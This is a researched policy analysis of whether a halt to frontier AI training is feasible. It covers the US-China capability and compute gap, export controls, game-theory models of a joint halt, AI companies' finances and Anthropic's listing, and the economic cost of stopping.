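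The gap in usable computing power is much larger than any gap in scores. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *2028* cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent as much total computing power as NVIDIA's in 2026. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and perhaps a hundred times as numerous. Those figures imply a ratio of 400 to 1, against 25 to 1 in the later estimate. Neither ratio measures the computing power Chinese companies can use, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. *2028* cites another estimate that if the United States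 tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

Both gaps matter for a halt. The gap in months indicates how long a Chinese company would take to reach the present American frontier, and the gap in computing power has more to do with how fast the company could go beyond it.

### Would China keep its speed if America stopped?

Chinese companies stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable model. Distillation is cheaper than discovering everything independently, but it needs a better model to copy. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) argues that the weak results of Moonshot's K3 on hacking lend the accusation some support. K3 may be weak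 there because American companies block many requests about hacking, which leaves less for others to copy.

Z.ai's experience suggests that distillation matters a good deal. The company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one anonymous source who attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation.

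If American companies stopped building better models, Chinese companies could still copy the existing ones, but after catching up they would have nothing better to copy. Suppose they start seven months behind and, to pick an illustrative figure, advance at half their usual speed once they catch up. After a 12-month American halt, they would be two and a half months ahead, rather than the five they would gain at full speed. Chinese laboratories do have strong researchers, and Amodei said in 2025 that DeepSeek had made some important innovations. Still, a company that copies can catch up more easily than it can pull ahead, so the first step of the argument probably overstates how much ground the United States would lose in a short halt.

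### Could an even race make a halt easier?

A close race may make a joint halt easier to reach. A government that is far ahead and expects to win has a lot to give up by stopping. If the two sides are level, each has a real chance of losing, and neither gives up a winning position by agreeing to stop. Two standard models from game theory help show when this works. In the table, the first number in each pair is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

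| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| US halts, China continues | 1, 5 | 1, 3 |
| US continues, China halts | 5, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by continuing, whether or not China halts. Continuing gives it 5 instead of 4 if China halts, and 2 instead of 1 if China continues. China faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they halted together.

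In the assurance game, the one difference is that being the only country to continue is worth 3, perhaps because its government fears losing control of what it builds. Each side then wants to halt if the other halts and to continue if the other continues. With these numbers, the United States should halt if it thinks the chance of China halting is above 50%. Either a joint halt or a race would last once both sides expected it.

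Which game the two countries are playing depends mainly on how dangerous their leaders think advanced AI is. A leader who expects it to be controllable will see a large gain from continuing alone, while one who expects it to kill everyone, whoever builds it, will see none. Amodei told Schneider that a truly convincing demonstration of danger to civilisation might change the game, though the arguments available in 2025 were nowhere near strong enough to make two rival superpowers pause. Such a demonstration would lower the payoff for continuing alone from 5 to 3.

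The size of the lead matters too. Suppose the United States were two years ahead and expected to build superintelligence first, and safely. It might then value continuing at 5 even if China also continued, and so reject a joint halt worth 4. Anthropic, by contrast, argues in *2028* that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. Such a lead might well help American negotiators get better terms on issues such as testing. But with a halt, the leader has more to lose by signing, and the follower may suspect that the purpose is to keep it in second place.

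Parity also makes cheating more tempting, because a small secret advance would put the cheater in front. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a cheater gets 5 if nobody notices and 2 if the other side finds out and resumes work. Complying is then the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. If a secret lead were worth 8 instead of 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed two in three. How well inspectors could detect secret training depends largely on whether they can keep track of chips.

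Even if Chinese and American models score equally on benchmarks, an American government with many times China's computing power could still expect to pull ahead, and might see a halt as giving up a win. Kimi K3's high rankings in July 2026 therefore did not by themselves make a joint halt more attractive to the United States.

Parity would be a much more serious obstacle to a halt by the United States alone than to a joint halt with China. The United States would no longer have a lead that gave it time to stop alone, but the two countries could still stop together, and parity might make an agreement look fairer.

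### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 8 September 2026, shortly before AI talks with China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He objected to pausing alone and did not say what the United States would do if China were willing to pause too. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, noted that Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American position.

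Chinese officials have not offered to pause, but they have shown some interest in the danger. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions for discussing AI in a post. The two sides should first distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules would apply equally to its own companies.

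The Center for American Progress argues that talks need mutual self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suggests that party leaders probably think they can control their own companies and worry more about an American company rushing out a model it cannot control. If so, they would gain something from an American halt even if China had to stop too.

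Some Chinese experts are more suspicious. After Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined its motives in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They pointed out that Anthropic had filed to go public three days earlier, and that a reputation for safety could raise its value. They also thought a pause was impractical because inspectors would struggle to detect hidden training, models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and no state wanted to restrict its own capabilities. These are academics' views, not government policy, but they show why Beijing might see an American proposal to stop as a way to protect American companies.

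The meetings have produced modest results. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the "AI red phone" that the Center for American Progress had recommended.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account repeated that AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement mentioned it, according to Voice of America. Neither government announced limits on training more capable models, but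 they now have a place to discuss such limits, a subject that Amodei said in 2025 was of little interest to the Chinese side.

### Changing the lead with export controls

The American lead depends partly on government policy. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. BIS used to refuse licences for certain chips by default, but since January 2026 it has considered each application on its merits under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

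Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which let them train models without importing any chips. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on. Many American companies are exempt from this requirement.

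Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the company, that Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to become a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 for the same reason.

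If Moonshot released a model four months behind the frontier and then nothing for a year, its best model would be 16 months behind at the end of that year, compared with ten months under its usual schedule. China's overall gap might grow less, because another Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

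These are forecasts, and the Moonshot figure describes a complete loss of access, which has not happened. Chinese companies may also find ways to build equally capable models with fewer resources. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. Amodei thought in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030.

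As of December 2026, therefore, China has not matched the American frontier on the measures that express the gap in months, despite the announcements in July. If it does catch up, American policy or a Chinese setback could open the gap again. The marker also has no fixed threshold, because the lead needed depends on the kind of halt. A seven-month lead is too short for a two-year American halt but long enough for a three-month one, and a joint halt requires no lead.

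However, export controls might make a joint halt harder to negotiate. China complains that the United States uses them to hold back Chinese development, and CCTV's first condition for talks was to separate security from competition. To get China to join a halt, the United States could offer to relax some controls, provided inspectors could check that the extra chips were not used for forbidden training.

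## Does it matter that AI companies can pay for training from their own revenue?

Training frontier models costs billions of dollars a year, and for most of their history OpenAI and Anthropic could afford it only with money from outside investors. Some people think this dependence gives investors the power to halt training, because they could stop investing if they became afraid of the technology or just of losing their money. On this view, investors lose that power once customers pay enough to cover the cost of training the next model.

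The technology investor Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt by selling the use of its models. The company can then spend the difference on training.

The marker matters only if investors would really have used the brake, and if nobody else has another one.

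### What counts as living off revenue?

A company can pass one test of profitability while failing another, so it helps to separate four terms:

- **Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly inference. A company that earns $100 and spends $60 on inference has a gross margin of 40 per cent.
- **Training cost** is what a company spends to produce a new model. A narrow definition counts only computing power, while a broad one adds researchers' pay and failed experiments. Company accounts include it under research and development (R&D).
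- **Operating profit** is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including inference, R&D, salaries and marketing, but before interest and tax. Companies often publish an "adjusted" figure that leaves out some costs, such as the shares they give to staff.
- **Free cash flow** is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. It can be positive when operating profit is negative, because paying staff in shares uses no cash.

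An AI company with a good gross margin may still need investors to pay for training. To do without them, it must sustain an operating profit or positive free cash flow for more than a quarter or two.

### Profitable models, unprofitable company

Dario Amodei has argued that AI companies' losses can hide a sound business. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, recounts an example that Amodei gave to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. Suppose that each later model also earns twice what it cost, but costs ten times as much as the one before. Leaving out the cost of inference, the accounts look like this, in billions of dollars:

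| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2026 | 20 | 100 | −80 |

The model trained in 2024 makes a $1 billion profit over its life. The company still loses $8 billion in 2025 because it is paying for another model that costs $10 billion.

If each model earns *r* times its cost, and each costs *g* times as much as the last, revenue covers *r*/*g* of the next model's cost. Here *r*/*g* is 2/10, so investors must supply the other 80 per cent. Revenue covers the whole cost only when *r* is at least as large as *g*. A company can reach that point by earning more from each model or by increasing its training budget more slowly. A self-funding company may therefore be advancing more slowly than a competitor that spends investors' money.

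In this example, if governments had banned new training at the start of 2025, the company would have made a profit of $2 billion that year instead of losing $8 billion. A company that stopped alone would not do so well for long, because its customers would leave for better models. Even under a general halt, competitors could catch up with the leader and force it to cut its prices.

### Do real models earn back their costs?

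In an Epoch AI newsletter, *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested Amodei's argument on OpenAI's GPT-5. They counted everything OpenAI sold between August and December 2025, the four months in which GPT-5 was its main model, because its costs are public only for the company as a whole. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

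OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release. The gross profit covered only 40 per cent of this, so on these figures GPT-5 lost money over its life. The result depends on which research counts as GPT-5's, because some of the $5 billion will have helped later models and some of the work behind GPT-5 was done earlier.

GPT-5 also had little time to earn money, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. At a gross profit of half a billion dollars a month, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to repay $5 billion. A general halt would give existing models that time, because nobody could release a better one. Companies' present losses therefore make the financial argument against a general halt look stronger than it is.

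### What the accounts show

In 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned enough to pay for its own R&D. Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $2.7 billion of it on inference, by Epoch AI's estimate. The remaining $1.8 billion would have covered 44 per cent of the $4.1 billion it spent on computing power for training. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on R&D, according to RTTNews, which was more than its revenue of about $13 billion even before counting the cost of inference.

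In November 2025 Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 (Fortune, 2025), but it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter its revenue rose to $17 billion but it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching scheme. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It has therefore had two profitable quarters in a row on this adjusted measure, but only one on the ordinary measure.

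OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter, but the company "remains far off from profitability", according to the Wall Street Journal (cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026)). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That figure excludes shares for staff, which cost more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter alone. OpenAI's revenue is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026)).

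| Measure, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | About 50% (mid-year) | 39% (first quarter) |
| Adjusted operating profit, as a share of revenue | 15% (third quarter) | −109% (third quarter) |
| Operating profit | $974 million (second quarter), −$567 million (third quarter) | −$9.3 billion (first quarter) |
| Free cash flow | About $3.45 billion (first half) | About −$3.7 billion (first quarter) |

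The gross margins come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Tully (2026) worked out Anthropic's free cash flow in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

OpenAI has a positive gross margin but fails the other tests. Anthropic passes all the tests in some periods, and its current revenue roughly covers its current training, but not its planned growth. The company has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so those payments alone would take all of it. To meet them comfortably, Anthropic needs much higher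 sales or investors' money.

The argument never applied to Google. Its advertising business has paid for its AI research for years, so venture capitalists could not have stopped that research by refusing to invest.

### Have investors ever slowed a lab?

There is no well-known case of investors withholding money from a frontier AI company to make it slow down. The most famous use of investors' influence had the opposite aim. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, and he was back in charge within five days. Although the dispute was not about a halt, it showed that a major investor would side with the chief executive if a board disrupted the business.

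If one investor withholds money to slow a company, another can supply it. A boycott would work only if nearly every large investor joined, and each would give up a possible fortune to those who did not. Investors also have reason to want faster progress. As Sevilla and colleagues point out, they commonly accept losses from a fast-growing company in the hope of later profits. Uber lost money for 14 years and accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year. Similarly, a new model that loses money may still help its developer raise funds for the next one, because it demonstrates progress. A company that needs investors is therefore under pressure to keep releasing better models, while one that pays for training from its own revenue could more easily wait.

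AI companies have continued to raise money easily. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing power.

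Even a complete boycott would take a while to work. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities in the spring, which would last almost five years at its first-quarter rate of spending. If it spent cash at the rate of its adjusted operating losses in the third quarter, the money would last about 20 months. A boycott would make OpenAI cancel its expansion well before it had to stop training.

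The claim is more convincing about a financial crash. If investors lost confidence in AI, a company with OpenAI's losses would have to cut back its training, while one with Anthropic's revenue might be able to continue. But nobody can cause a crash at the moment the danger from AI requires one. A crash would also leave Google able to continue, and it could end as soon as investors regained confidence.

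### Suppliers and lenders

A company that no longer needs investors still needs chips, buildings and electricity, most of which belong to others. In 2025 more than half of OpenAI's R&D costs were for services from Microsoft. Anthropic's suppliers include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which designs chips with Google (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone, or 14 per cent of the total.

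Some of these suppliers could cut Anthropic off quickly. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX, which also owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026). A supplier that ends a contract can take away computers already in use, not just limit future spending as an investor does by refusing to buy shares.

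Suppliers of computing power, like investors, have a reason not to cut off AI companies, since they earn more as those companies grow. Anthropic has also spread its purchases across suppliers, so no single one could stop it. Suppliers matter for a halt because there are few of them for governments to regulate. An order barring the large cloud companies from supplying computing power for prohibited training runs would affect Anthropic and OpenAI whether or not they made a profit.

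The contracts make a halt more expensive for the companies that signed them. Tully found that $441 billion (70 per cent) of $630 billion in Anthropic computing deals was non-cancellable. Anthropic has to pay that whether or not it uses the capacity. If a halt stopped it training larger models, it would have to find other uses for the machines, negotiate an end to the contracts or ask the government for compensation.

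Lenders would probably be less hostile to a halt than shareholders, who have paid for growth. Lenders want interest and repayment, which existing models could provide if people kept paying to use them. But debt makes it hard for a company to give up the revenue it already has, so lenders would probably resist a halt that switched off existing models.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied publicly to list its shares, and trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The shares opened 34 per cent above their offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

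Anthropic's shareholders, unlike those of most listed companies, cannot vote to replace the board under the structure described in its *Form S-1* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and a further class, held mostly by strategic business partners, carries none.

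People who spoke to Weinberg and Pau (2026) for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the founders wanted this protection from outside shareholders. It prevents shareholders from voting to slow the company down, but also from removing leaders who agree to a halt. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. The trust and the founders would have unusual freedom to stop if they wanted to.

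AI companies that can pay for training from their own revenue may still not choose to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, calls for slower development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Since Amodei supports slowing down only if others do too, a halt is more likely to come from governments than from Anthropic.

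Shareholders still have some influence through the share price. A low price would make it expensive for Anthropic to sell more shares or pay staff with them. The listing also requires the company to publish audited accounts and describe its risks, which helps outsiders see what it is doing.

But it gives many more people a financial reason to oppose a halt. According to Fortune (2026), a $2 trillion company would need annual profits of around $59 billion to $79 billion to be priced like other large technology companies. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, a rate of $10 billion a year. A halt could cost shareholders much of the growth they have paid for, even if every current customer stayed.

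### What revenue gives governments

A company with large sales has more to defend, but a government can also threaten to take more away from it. A casino that funds itself from its own revenue still has to close if it loses its licence. A government could likewise let AI companies sell their existing models only if they stopped training more capable ones. That threat would mean little to a start-up with few customers and a large sum from investors, but a company in Anthropic's position would be risking $17 billion of revenue a quarter.

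To enforce such a licence, officials would have to know how a company divides its computing power between training and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier companies publish this split, and Anthropic has offered to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Karpf objects that similar supervision works in banks only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines.

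Legal liability restrains a company less as it gets richer, unless the penalties grow too. A penalty that would once have forced it to stop training can soon become an ordinary business expense. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had copied pirated books. That was more than its revenue for the quarter, which was about $1.4 billion. A year later, the same amount would have been 9 per cent of its quarterly revenue.

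An ordinary tax on profits would do little to discourage training, because a company can reduce its taxable profit by spending more on R&D. A tax on training itself would have more effect. In Amodei's example, where a model earns twice its cost, a tax equal to the training cost would take away the whole profit. That would be more likely to deter a company that has to cover its costs from revenue than one whose investors already accept losses on each model in the hope of dominating the market later.

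These methods work best on companies that earn a lot from AI in the country that regulates them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Threatening their sales would therefore put less pressure on them, and the Chinese government would have to rely more on direct orders or control of their computing power.

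## Has AI spending become too large a part of the US economy to stop?

Stopping AI companies from training better models would also take business from builders, chip suppliers and power companies, and many citizens would lose money on their shares. Some people think these losses would now be too large for any American government to accept. Whether they are right depends on how much AI spending a halt would end and how much of the economy depends on that spending.

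### How much the companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the plans of the four largest spenders:

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | Up to $205 billion |
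| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | Up to about $740 billion |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), so the total has risen by up to 80 per cent in a year. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that these four companies and Oracle will together spend around $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027.

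The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so $795 billion is about 2.5 per cent of it. That figure somewhat overstates these companies' share of the US economy, because they also build data centres abroad and Amazon spends some of its money on warehouses.

Bloomberg counted a much larger sum, more than $3 trillion, in future spending that the five companies had committed to by late October (reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. It is not comparable with one year's output, because a 30-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $30 billion to the total but only $1 billion to annual spending.

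### How AI spending counts towards growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the first three terms include money spent on foreign goods, which the country did not produce.

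An item's contribution to GDP growth is the change in that item divided by the previous period's GDP. Suppose GDP was $1,000 last year and AI investment rises from $20 to $30. AI investment contributes 10/1,000, or one percentage point. But if $7 of the extra $10 pays for chips made in Taiwan, imports rise by $7, which subtracts 0.7 points and leaves a net contribution of 0.3 points.

This subtraction explains much of the disagreement about how much AI is supporting the American economy. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026), while investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment has added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist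 Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported a similarly high estimate.

The economist Menzie Chinn compared imports with investment in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). In the third quarter, the negative contribution from imported computers, parts and semiconductors roughly cancelled out the positive contribution from computer and software investment.

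A halt could still harm the economy, because contributions to growth measure changes in spending, whereas a halt would threaten the spending itself. If the five companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their investment would add nothing to growth, but builders would have as much work as before. If the companies spent much less, many builders would lose their jobs.

The damage also depends on the multiplier, the total change in output for each dollar of spending added or removed. A builder who loses a job stops eating out, for example, so the restaurant loses income too. Chinn thinks the multiplier may be small for chips and computers, since most of that money goes abroad to places such as Taiwan, and larger for the construction of data centres and power stations.

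AI investment has also displaced other activity, some of which would return after a halt. Data centre builders compete with everyone else for workers, and Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in all other business structures has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, largely because mortgages have become more expensive. Long-term interest rates have risen by about one percentage point in the past year, and many economists blame AI borrowing for most of that rise, though Baker is not sure they are right. An electrician who leaves a data centre site can wire houses instead, but housebuilders may take a year or more to start new projects.

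### Shares, loans and power contracts

American households own a large part of the stock market, and they spend more when their shares rise. In the third quarter consumer spending grew at a 3.8 per cent rate, although total wages after inflation had risen only 0.6 per cent over the past year. Baker thinks richer households were probably spending some of their stock market gains. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) attributes the past year's rise in share prices mainly to optimism about AI.

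The share of the stock market that a halt would affect depends on which companies count as AI companies. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But Apple earns most of its money from phones and Tesla from cars, and the group leaves out chip designers such as Broadcom.

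Debt could do more damage than falling share prices. When the dot-com boom ended in 2000, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value, but the recession that followed was short and mild, partly because shareholders bore most of the losses. The 2008 crash was much worse because banks had lent heavily against houses and cut their lending to everyone when those loans went bad.

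A company that borrows to build a data centre may pledge the building and its chips as collateral and repay the loan from a tenant's rent. If the tenant stops paying, the lender is left with chips that other owners are trying to sell at the same time. The risk is growing. The big technology companies used to pay for most of their construction out of profits, but Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in, according to The Next Web.

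Power companies face a similar problem if they build plants and transmission lines for data centres that then need less electricity than expected. Unless the data centre has promised a minimum payment, the power company may try to recover the cost from its other customers. But where electricity is scarce, those customers might be glad of the spare capacity.

If AI companies cannot cancel their contracts, a halt would hurt their shareholders more and their suppliers less. Most of Anthropic's big computing deals cannot be cancelled, so its suppliers would still get their money after a halt and could keep paying their own staff and lenders.

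### What would a halt on training leave?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running, so a programmer who uses one to write code would still have it after a halt. Users' dependence on these models makes it expensive to switch them off, but adds much less to the cost of ending the training of new ones.

Existing models would slowly become outdated, because a model learns nothing new after training and the draft treaty limits further training of old models. Companies could partly offset this by letting models search the web, as many already do.

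Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much computing power a halt to training would free for other uses. Epoch AI estimates that training took 60 per cent of the company's spending on computing power in 2025. If Anthropic had stopped training, inference would have had to grow to two and a half times its level to fill the same machines. That much growth is plausible, because the company's quarterly revenue has since grown about twelvefold, but customers came partly because the models kept improving.

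Companies would probably still build some new data centres as more people started using existing models, but they would have little reason to build the enormous sites they have planned for future training. The chips they already own might hold their value longer than usual, because the draft treaty also restricts the design of better ones, but only if there was enough inference to keep them in use.

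Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction rather than training. Builders and power companies could therefore lose more from it than from a ban on training, even though it would do less to hold back AI.

The greatest loss from a halt on training would be the profits that investors expect from better models. Nvidia and other chip suppliers are especially vulnerable because they depend on new orders. Data centre owners could still rent out the machines they have.

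### A rough estimate of the cost

Simple assumptions can show how large the loss might be. Suppose that after a halt the five big companies cut their spending by $400 billion, about half the 2026 total, and that half of that money would have bought imports. Suppose also that American households lose $10 trillion on their shares and spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar lost, which is within the usual range of economists' estimates.

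| Channel | Loss of American output in a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| Household spending | $300 billion | 0.9% |
| Total | $500 billion | 1.6% |

An economy growing at 3.4 per cent would lose almost half a year's growth. If the multiplier doubled the loss, growth would almost stop, and a credit crisis could push the country into a serious recession. But the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could cut interest rates, and Congress could spend more. In September 2026 traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates because inflation was too high, so it had room to cut them if demand fell.

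Each of these assumptions could be badly wrong. But a loss of this size would be comparable to a recession, and governments have accepted bigger losses. In the spring of 2020, when states closed businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19, American output fell by about 8 per cent in a single quarter. But voters could see the danger of the virus for themselves, and most expected the closures to be short.

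The marker also lacks a threshold. People who say AI spending has become too large to stop rarely specify a share of GDP at which a halt would become unaffordable. The spending planned for 2027 would make a halt more expensive than it would be now, but that expense would still have to be weighed against the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

### How markets reacted to calls for a slowdown

Investors got an early test on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already publicly opposed a slowdown.

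On the Monday the S&P 500 fell by only 0.48 per cent. Technology shares lost 1.67 per cent, while communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79 per cent (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026)). An index of semiconductor shares fell much further, by 5.86 per cent, and Nvidia fell by 3.36 per cent, the Korean news site inews24 reported. Erik Kratz, an investment manager quoted by Reuters, said chip suppliers are the most exposed if models improve more slowly. Alphabet and Meta buy chips, so they might save money if AI development slowed.

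These movements are weak evidence of what an enforced halt would do. Oil prices and interest rates were rising on the same day, which also pushed shares down. President Trump called the warnings about AI safety "a hoax", so investors had no reason to expect the government to force a halt. Another investment manager, Chuck Carlson, told Reuters that the problem would come if companies cancelled orders and construction deals, and that so far there had been only talk.

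On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days. Parekh recounts that Amodei proposed a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

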